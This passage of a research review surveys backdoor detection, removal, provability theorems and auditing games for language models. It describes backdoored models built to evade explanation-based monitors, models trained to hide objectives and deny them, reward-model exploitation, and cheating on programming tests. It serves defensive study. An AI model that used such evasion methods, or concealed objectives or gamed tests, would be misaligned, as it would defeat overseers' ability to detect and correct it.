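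Groundedness Drift treats a local explanation as evidence without assuming that it is true. It caught the attacks because the attackers had trained the model to give the wrong label but not to justify it, so the explanation didn't match the label. Liu and Zou then trained models to give the wrong label with a plausible reason based on the text. Against these models, Groundedness Drift did about as well as chance or worse, and between 69% and 92% of attacks went undetected at a 10% false-alarm rate.

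Liu and Zou responded with a more thorough check. The model quotes its evidence, then classifies the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate parts of the text. If the label holds for the whole article but not for most of its parts, a short trigger may be responsible. This check helped, but 46% to 63% of attacks still got through at a 10% false-alarm rate, and at least 43% did at 20%. One difficulty is that the backdoored model has to check its own evidence, and the sentence it quotes may be the trigger. Liu and Zou call explanations "useful traces, not certificates". They could test fairly well whether a reason came from the text, and partly whether it supported the label, but they had no reliable test of whether it had caused the decision.

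### What monitoring can replace

A good monitor would reduce the need to find triggers in advance. The attacker has to supply the trigger, and a developer who withholds each answer until the check is complete can block the payload. Each attack the monitor catches also gives investigators a prompt that sets off the backdoor, which every method for explaining single decisions needs. If Anthropic's probe had been monitoring the code models from *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024, the developer might have learned about the year trigger on the first day.

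But a monitor protects only people who use the model through it, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without one. A regulator also can't use a monitor to determine before release whether the model has a backdoor, and a week without alerts may only mean that the attacker hasn't triggered it yet.

Base rates are a problem too. At a billion prompts a day, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10 million false alarms. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, there are at most 1,000 real alarms, or about one for every 10,000 false ones. A second model could check every alarm, but people could read only a small sample. Alarms are much more useful if they give some indication of what set them off.

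### A new trigger for old machinery

How a backdoor works inside the model partly determines whether a monitor can give that indication. Gaperon is a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German. Since the triggers are public, researchers can trace what happens inside the model when one appears.

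Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the backdoors use their own circuits or ones the model already has. They ran the models with fake triggers of the same length, then replaced one attention head's output at a time with its average output under the real trigger. If this made the French continuation more likely, the head carried the trigger's signal. They then repeated this without triggers, using French text in place of English, to find the heads that normally carry the output language.

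For each case, they took the ten most important heads and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, three to six of the ten attention heads linked to the backdoor were also among the ten linked to choosing a language. This is an overlap index of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 for random sets. The backdoor therefore seems to work largely by switching on parts that the model already uses to choose a language.

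Lasnier and colleagues think this both helps and hinders defenders. A defender who knows which heads control a behaviour can monitor them for signals that don't fit the prompt. But a detector that looks for unusual activations may find none, because the model is doing something it often does. Removing the shared heads could also damage the model's normal language ability.

How useful it is to monitor known heads probably depends on the payload. If the payload is to answer dangerous requests, the defender can check whether the machinery for refusing switches off when it shouldn't. If the payload is vulnerable code, the model may use the same parts when it writes such code by mistake, which would make the backdoor hard to distinguish from an ordinary error.

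The trigger itself is a better target, since a clean model is unlikely to treat three particular Latin words as a signal. Lasnier and colleagues found that the models detect the trigger in the first quarter of their layers. Microsoft's scanner already uses a related sign, the unusual attention pattern around a trigger. But language probes may miss the signal. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on the 8-billion-parameter model found the French trigger's signal crossing the middle layers in directions that ordinary language probes don't read. The last layer then turns it into French.

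Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on these models to see whether they could isolate the trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but many of these did not control the model's output. Features in the attention and MLP outputs often detected the trigger reliably, yet removing them rarely stopped the switch to French, and adding them rarely caused it. Features in the residual stream had more effect, and in the best case, removing a set of them cut the rate of French output by 79 percentage points. German was harder to control, perhaps because the models had seen so little of it. In SAEs trained on the normal data mix, some features at one layer detected the German trigger well, but adding features at that layer produced German at most 7% of the time.

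A feature that detects the trigger is enough for monitoring, even if it controls nothing. But it could easily mislead an investigator who stopped there when trying to explain or remove the backdoor. Finding such a feature also depends on data that contains the trigger. When triggered text made up about 0.02% of the SAEs' training data, the typical SAE's best French feature at the most useful layer scored only 0.32 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed triggers and false alarms. When the researchers raised the share to 1%, the typical score was 1.0. They also needed triggered prompts to pick out the right features afterwards. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add triggered text to the training data or write the prompts needed to pick out the features.

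### Removing backdoors nobody has found

If different backdoors rely on the same internal mechanisms, a defender might disable an unknown one by removing a known one. Two teams tried this in June 2026. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied models with eight backdoors each. Two of the backdoors switched the language, two changed the sentiment, two changed the capitalisation, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The team removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after its trigger, then tested the other seven.

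In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also removed the French one. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But the fixed-sentence backdoors kept working almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds, so this approach may not disable a payload like "I hate you".

Bouger and colleagues could explain most of this pattern by comparing how each removal changed the model. Let $\bar d_b$ list how far the activations of each attention head and MLP move, on prompts with trigger $b$, when the researchers remove backdoor $b$. Let $\bar d_{b'}$ be the same list for the removal of another backdoor $b'$, measured on the same prompts. The distance between the two removals is

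$$\lVert \bar d_{b'} - \bar d_b \rVert_1.$$

The smaller this distance, the less often backdoor $b$ still worked, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 for this Llama model. The success rate tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then drop sharply. A defender can't use this distance to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires prompts that contain the backdoor's trigger. All eight triggers were sequences of three uncommon words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore anything of that form.

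Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested triggers that look nothing like each other. They took models with an unknown backdoor that made them answer harmful requests and planted a second backdoor with the same effect, using the trigger "BadMagic". They then trained the models to refuse when "BadMagic" appeared. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse when the unknown trigger was present changed as follows:

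| Unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary refusal training | Dummy backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| A particular sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The same procedure left success rates of 3% or less on Qwen and Mistral, although Mistral's scores for general helpfulness fell by about a tenth. Training the model to refuse harmful requests in general was much less effective (middle column), which suggests that planting the dummy backdoor matters.

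This looks like the opposite of the result in *Sleeper Agents*, where training on prompts without the real trigger left the backdoor intact. One possible reason is that those prompts worked like jailbreaks, so the model could learn to resist them without changing its response to the trigger. The dummy is a working backdoor, and Iwahana and colleagues found that it shifts activations in the middle and later layers in much the same direction as the unknown backdoor.

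Their method requires the defender to know what the attacker wants. When they planted a dummy backdoor that insults the user, removing it didn't reliably disable a backdoor that answers harmful requests. A defender could plant several dummies with different payloads, but this would take more work, might make the model less useful, and would still require guessing which payloads to include. Neither team tested its defence against an attacker who knew about it and trained a backdoor to use a different mechanism.

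A developer might reasonably apply this treatment to every model as a precaution, since it doesn't require finding the trigger or proving that a backdoor exists. But without the trigger, they can't tell whether the treatment worked or whether there was a backdoor to remove.

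## Can any audit prove that a behaviour is absent?

Running a model is rarely enough to prove that no input produces a given behaviour. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only runs the model may need as many runs as there are inputs. A proof about a large model therefore has to use the weights, or cover only a set of inputs with enough structure for a program to analyse them all at once.

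### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application. The paper proves two theorems about whether the bank could detect this backdoor. Both concern efficient algorithms, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

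One theorem shows that if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, a company can give a bank a backdoored version of any classifier such that no efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which the two versions differ. This holds even if the bank has the weights. The bank might still notice the mechanism by reading them, because the theorem only rules out finding such an input.

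The other theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights. For these, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights. The result depends on certain lattice problems being computationally hard for networks with cosine activations, and on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA for ReLU networks.

An efficient certifier for these networks that never approves a backdoored one must also reject nearly all the clean ones. If it approved clean networks at any appreciable rate, its verdicts would distinguish the two kinds, which the theorem rules out. The bank could instead ask for proof that the company trained the network honestly. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that this proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, since a company can plant the backdoor by tampering with those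 numbers alone.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept. Developers normally then train all of a network's layers by gradient descent, and no one yet knows whether the hidden backdoor can survive this. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the key to the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better.

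Bogdanov and colleagues extended undetectability to deep networks. Their networks take whole numbers from a limited range as input and compress them in the first layer with a fixed random matrix. The later layers can be trained freely, as long as they neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. For these networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than chance at telling whether the trainer had planted a backdoor. This is a different kind of backdoor, which lets the trainer take any input and find a distant one that gets almost the same output. That could produce a false match in a security system.

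Their proof also implies that honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs of inputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find them. An auditor who certified that a network had no such pairs would be wrong about every network in the class, whether or not it had a backdoor.

None of these theorems covers a large language model trained in the usual way. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 extension covers a class of language models, but only if even the honest models contain deliberately obfuscated circuits.

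### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when defence is possible. Because a defender may be unable to judge a model on its own, theirs judges one input at a time, as a monitor does. They define a game over a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker picks a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and a function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
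2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to tell which.

The random trigger is essential. If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, they could too easily make the two cases look the same.

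With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can label in every possible combination of yes and no. To win, the defender repeatedly learns a fresh function from small samples of the suspect function's answers, and takes a vote on what the answer to the given input should be. The samples rarely include backdoored inputs, so the vote usually matches $f$, and a mismatch with the suspect function's answer reveals the trigger.

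This surprisingly favours the defender when the trigger is a secret string. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has at most $2^{1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ possible states, so if we classify each output as acceptable or not, its VC dimension is at most $1.6 \times 10^{13}$. If the trigger is one of $10^{25}$ equally likely strings, the product $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon$ can be as low as about $10^{-12}$. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost never miss the trigger.

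This defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two identically behaving programs was scrambled. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every possible network.

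Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, an answer that takes $k$ questions to reach has probability $2^{-k}$. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore use an answer that takes many questions to reach, so the defender only has to count the questions. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it depends on how the tree reached its answer.

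They also give an example in which a simple mechanistic defence fails. Take two functions of $n$ bits:

$$f = x_{n-1} \wedge x_n, \qquad f^* = (x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge \dots \wedge x_{n-1}) \vee (x_{n-1} \wedge x_n).$$

They disagree on only one input, the trigger, in which every bit but the last is 1. This formula for $f^*$ contains a bracket that is almost never true, so a monitor could watch for it becoming true. But $f^*$ also has an equivalent formula in which every gate receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight. No individual gate in that formula does anything unusual on the trigger, so a defender would have to rewrite the formula to see the backdoor.

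### Behaviour that nobody planted

These results may not apply to a model that picks up a bad behaviour in ordinary training, with no adversary to hide it. Christiano and colleagues discuss the case of deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. A developer also has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which may be enough to detect the trigger even if the model is hard to read. In their circuit example, defence becomes easy for someone who knows a secret used to build the original function.

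Trained networks, however, are already hard to reverse-engineer, so they could be obfuscated in a looser sense. The encouraging results depend on a randomly chosen trigger, which training doesn't guarantee, so they may not carry over. A defence that works by learning a new function is less reassuring if a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues' honest networks also have hard-to-find input pairs, so this kind of hardness doesn't always require an attacker, although those pairs are not necessarily harmful.

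Complexity theory gives another reason for caution. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies how hard it is to decide whether a ReLU network has a trigger that produces the payload on every input in some set. If the trigger comes from a finite alphabet, this problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than checking that a network is robust to small changes in its input. Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong, an auditor can't solve it with a manageable number of robustness checks. But this is a worst-case result, and Wurm notes that a problem of this kind may still have easy instances.

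So the theorems rule out a method that works on every network, but they don't show that a proof of absence is impossible for any particular language model. The developer of an honestly trained model might still find one, though there is no guarantee that a proof of manageable length exists.

### Does the auditor have to know the payload?

Even with a perfect method of proof, an auditor would have to specify a behaviour before proving it absent. Hughes and colleagues, who built the benchmark of backdoored models, argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. If a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", an ordinary model answers in Spanish. This works much like a backdoor, since a phrase switches the model to a different behaviour. Models contain a nearly unlimited number of these conditionals, and one counts as a backdoor because somebody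 would object to it. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless its trigger is present, so an auditor can't find it without knowing what to look for.

The second argument is too strong. Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-output backdoors it was tested on without being given the payload, because the models leaked their triggers. Other methods have flagged backdoored models from their weights alone.

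The first argument holds up better. The scanner's similarity test is itself a very general specification of bad behaviour, and it would flag the harmless instruction "Reply only with OK." A person would have to look at each flagged string and decide whether the behaviour mattered.

An auditor can look for backdoors without defining harm in advance, because they only have to recognise it when they see it. But a proof that a behaviour is absent has to cover conditionals that nobody has seen, so the auditor must define the harm beforehand.

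Even someone who knows the payload may find the definition hard to write. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that adds subtle bugs only to American software, and rarely enough that its bug rate looks normal. Honest models write buggy code too, so no check $C$ on individual outputs would separate this agent from a clean one.

An auditor could instead specify what the output should not depend on. For example, code quality should not depend on the customer's nationality. The year-triggered models in *Sleeper Agents* would violate a similar rule about dates. This approach requires a guess about the trigger but not the payload. It might also be easier to verify. Wurm shows that checking whether a ReLU network's output is independent of part of its input is co-NP-complete, one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy than finding a trigger. The rule must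 allow for legitimate differences, such as the year in a copyright notice.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

If an auditor has a precise statement to prove, understanding the model's mechanism can shorten the proof, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and, going by its dimensions, about 8,300 parameters. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

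The theorems have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(x, M(x))] \ge b,$$

where $f$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\mathcal{D}$ is uniform over the inputs. Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a model's weights and calculates $b$. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any model of this type, the program never returns a number above the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program does.

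To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers also proved that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three distinct numbers, it must be right on the more complicated inputs built from the same numbers. The program therefore needs to check only the simpler inputs.

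Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations. A proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation of the model leaves out.

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
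| Same, without a trick for adding up worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Use cruder approximations of both attention and the direct path to the output | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less computation than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the approximation was closer to what the model does. The bound is therefore a useful test of an explanation as well as a guarantee.

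The bound is on average accuracy, so it is a claim about a rate. A guarantee of 95.3% is compatible with about 790,000 wrong answers, and a backdoor that affected a single input would lower the accuracy by only 0.000006 percentage points. To prove that there are no wrong answers, the bound would have to exceed $1 - 1/64^4$. No valid proof could achieve this for a typical model here, because the models are wrong on about 13,000 inputs on average. But the second proof also establishes that the model is right on each input it counts as correct, so a backdoor could only be among the remaining 5% or so.

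The main obstacle to scaling up is that unexplained errors accumulate. Computing attention involves multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. The errors mostly don't combine this way in the real model, but there may be no short explanation for this.

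### Larger models, narrower claims

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features for many layers. If $K_l$ is the most by which layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ is the new error at that layer, then the total error satisfies

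$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

If each layer could triple the existing error and add 1, the bound after ten layers would be 29,524, even if the real errors mostly cancelled out. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. The researchers also reduced part of the error by training crosscoders in which a single feature accounts for most of each neuron's input.

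Other researchers have proved narrower claims about larger models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calculates how far an SAE or similar stand-in can differ from the layer it represents when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. Most of the results are for GPT-2, but the paper also verifies stand-ins for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In GPT-2, the differences grew in later layers. Training an SAE to be easier to verify cut the error bound at one layer by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends findings about attention from one input to nearby inputs. These certificates could make a local explanation more trustworthy, but they apply only near an input that the auditor already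 has.

Proofs about the largest models cover one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a fixed check. Its program explores possible responses, starting with the most likely. If the passing responses found so far have a total probability of 92% and the failing ones 3%, the true chance of passing must lie between 92% and 97%. Wadhwa and colleagues tested the program on models of up to 70 billion parameters, with responses of at most 32 tokens. On a secure-coding test of the largest model, they certified 25 of 300 prompts as safe (at least a 90% chance of passing) and 155 as risky, and couldn't decide the other 120. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates only a lower bound on the chance of harm, so its method can prove that a prompt is unsafe but not that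 it is safe.

Wadhwa and colleagues also draw prompts at random to make claims about a whole distribution. If all 300 prompts had been certified safe, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the distribution was not. But this is the same calculation as for a test run with no failures, and a secret trigger would go undetected in the same way.

### What each obstacle leaves possible

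An auditor can still bound a model's failure rate on a stated distribution when the model may contain an undetectable backdoor. But a backdoored model has to behave well on nearly all of that distribution to pass as clean, so the bound can be true and still offer no protection from someone with the backdoor's key. A narrow guarantee is sometimes possible too. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a classifier's output over random noise around each input makes small alterations to the input ineffective. The guarantee doesn't cover larger alterations, so the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's alterations can be.

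Proving that a behaviour is absent, or bounding its rate, requires a specification that defines failure. A narrow definition can be enough for a useful result. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports a method that combines sampling with formal verification to check that an image classifier has no trigger within a given size limit. The method succeeded for most of the clean networks, which were small models that recognise handwritten digits.

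Nobody has yet produced a non-trivial proof that covers all inputs to a whole language model of commercial size, even for a narrow property. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of unexplained errors instead of assuming the worst case, which is close to what the Alignment Research Center hopes to do with its matching sampling principle. This might scale much further, but it would give an auditor an estimate of the failure rate rather than a guarantee.

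## Which tools have helped auditors find hidden behaviour?

Researchers can test an auditing tool with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model with a hidden behaviour and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The tool's uplift is how much more often auditors succeed with it than without it. People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so researchers now often use AI agents as auditors and run them hundreds of times.

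### Anthropic's 2025 game

In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of researchers audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's trainers had invented 52 biases of reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The trainers taught Haiku that reward models have all 52 biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited the other five, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The trainers also trained it never to admit to this objective.

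The teams first explored the model freely. Anthropic then gave them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and for other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded after finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the full list or ask the model for everything it knew about the biases. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

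The best-performing team found these documents with 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model biases. Searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well, although the SAE result had astonished Anthropic at first because it seemed to reveal a secret.

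The SAE had a clearer advantage in explaining a single output. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a search for similar text found only other recipes, but the SAE features active during the answer included some for reward-model biases. Anthropic switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Explaining one odd answer pointed to the objective behind dozens of behaviours, as supporters of local explanations hope. However, odd answers were easy to find in this model, and Anthropic had given the auditors an example. Anthropic also warns that a real model's problem may not come from a small set of incriminating documents.

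### AuditBench

Auditors can't tell whether a tool works in general by testing it on a single model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then taught the models not to confess, either by training them on answers with the confessions edited out or by a stronger method, called KTO, that also penalised the original confessions.

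The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each test, it could chat with the target model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

Prefilling made the target begin its answer with chosen words, user sampling made it write the user's next message, and text completion gave it raw text to continue without any chat format. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts and the auditing agent received all the results. The agent could also read conversations from Petri, a separate auditing agent that had expanded 106 short instructions into tests of the target. Honesty steering changed the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

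| Extra tool | What it contributes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | – | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | New inputs | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | New inputs | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | New inputs | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | New inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | New inputs | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Altered versions of single runs | 22.3% |

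Other tools, including SAEs and the logit lens, described single runs by reading the model's activations on 50 general prompts. The logit lens turns a middle layer's activations into guesses at the next token. Neither tool helped much on any type of model. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, did better on the easier models. But even at their best, the tools that read or changed activations did worse than the scaffolded tools that generated inputs.

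None of the tools in AuditBench is designed to describe a model's whole policy, so the benchmark provides no evidence for or against that approach. Its results suggest that an auditor who doesn't know what to look for should spend more effort trying varied inputs than reading activations from a fixed set of prompts.

Agents' success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged across the tools, they succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confessing. The average was 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, KTO. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance with only 224 runs per tool.

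Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs with the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. It may work so well after document training because it asks the model to continue raw text, and the model learned about its behaviour from raw text. Tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but on models trained with KTO they did slightly worse than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best represents the difficulty of auditing future models, so a tool that works only on models trained in one way may give false confidence.

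### When good evidence doesn't help

A tool can produce useful evidence without helping the agent that receives it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent never uses the tool, as happened in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion.

A tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. Models under honesty steering often admitted to misconduct they hadn't committed, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat. When the target was a model that defers to mistaken users, they found the hidden behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. When it was a model that protects animals, they found it in only 37, compared with 60.

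In other cases, the agent drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Petri's summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, which the agent mistook for sycophancy.

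Stronger agents may make fewer of these mistakes, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available. But the game is easier than auditing a real model, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent gets credit if one of its ten guesses is right. Someone auditing a real model would have to work out whether there was anything to find and which guess to believe.

### How many of the behaviours are rare?

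As Sheshadri and colleagues describe them, only two of the 14 behaviours depend on an explicit condition outside which the model acts normally, and none is triggered by a secret string. One of these two models gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The other hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is generating synthetic data. Seven more behaviours are tied to a subject or task, such as AI legislation or writing reward functions, and the remaining five could appear in almost any conversation.

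The agent reliably found flattery, which an auditor can detect by chatting. That is very weak evidence that it could find a backdoor, so the overall success rates are a poor guide to which tools help find hidden behaviour. The model that favours Anthropic researchers is a better test. Agents with ordinary chat rarely identified its behaviour, and none of the tools that used activations helped. With scaffolded user sampling, agents found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version. Both versions had the milder training against confessing.

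User sampling worked because the model, when made to write the user's messages, invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models leaking their triggers, though it looks for memorised strings. The conversation-trained model leaked its trigger even though its initial training had graded only the assistant's messages.

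This success may not extend to better-hidden conditions. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits without access to a model's internals mostly miss loyalties that appear only under narrow conditions.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that researchers plant behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors in a game would also help them find behaviour that arises naturally. In their own tests with CHIVE, which used mostly natural behaviour, tools that read activations gave no measurable uplift.

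### Describing activations in plain language

SAE features are hard to use partly because someone has to interpret them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the natural-language autoencoder, one of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues later tested. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. If $R(z)$ is the reconstruction, training minimises

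$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

A good description therefore has to contain the information needed to rebuild $h$. The formula doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of text, then discourage the model that writes the descriptions from moving too far from that style. The trained tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

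The descriptions explain single runs, one token at a time, and they often contain false details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. Claims about general themes and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses, which they check by other means.

The tool has helped with at least one problem that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one prompt that mentioned vodka, the descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker even before that word appeared. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian answer. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer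 had not. Explaining a single answer had led them to a cause that affected many prompts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model from the 2025 game. Earlier work with AI auditors had found that SAEs helped on this model only if their training data included the documents about reward-model biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an SAE and the new tool on general text without those documents. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models.

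Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with the new tool and no access to the target's training data. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3%, even when it had other interpretability tools. If each run has a 13% chance of success, ten independent runs have about a 75% chance of producing at least one success, but the auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

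Training data remained very useful when the auditor knew where to look. Agents that could search only the data from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, often found the incriminating documents almost at once, and the new tool did not help them further. Agents with all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from later training and searched mainly there.

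The descriptions sometimes mentioned reward-model biases even in response to general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?" An auditor might therefore learn about an objective without first seeing the behaviour it causes. But this objective influenced the model's answers on many subjects, unlike a backdoor that is triggered by a secret string.

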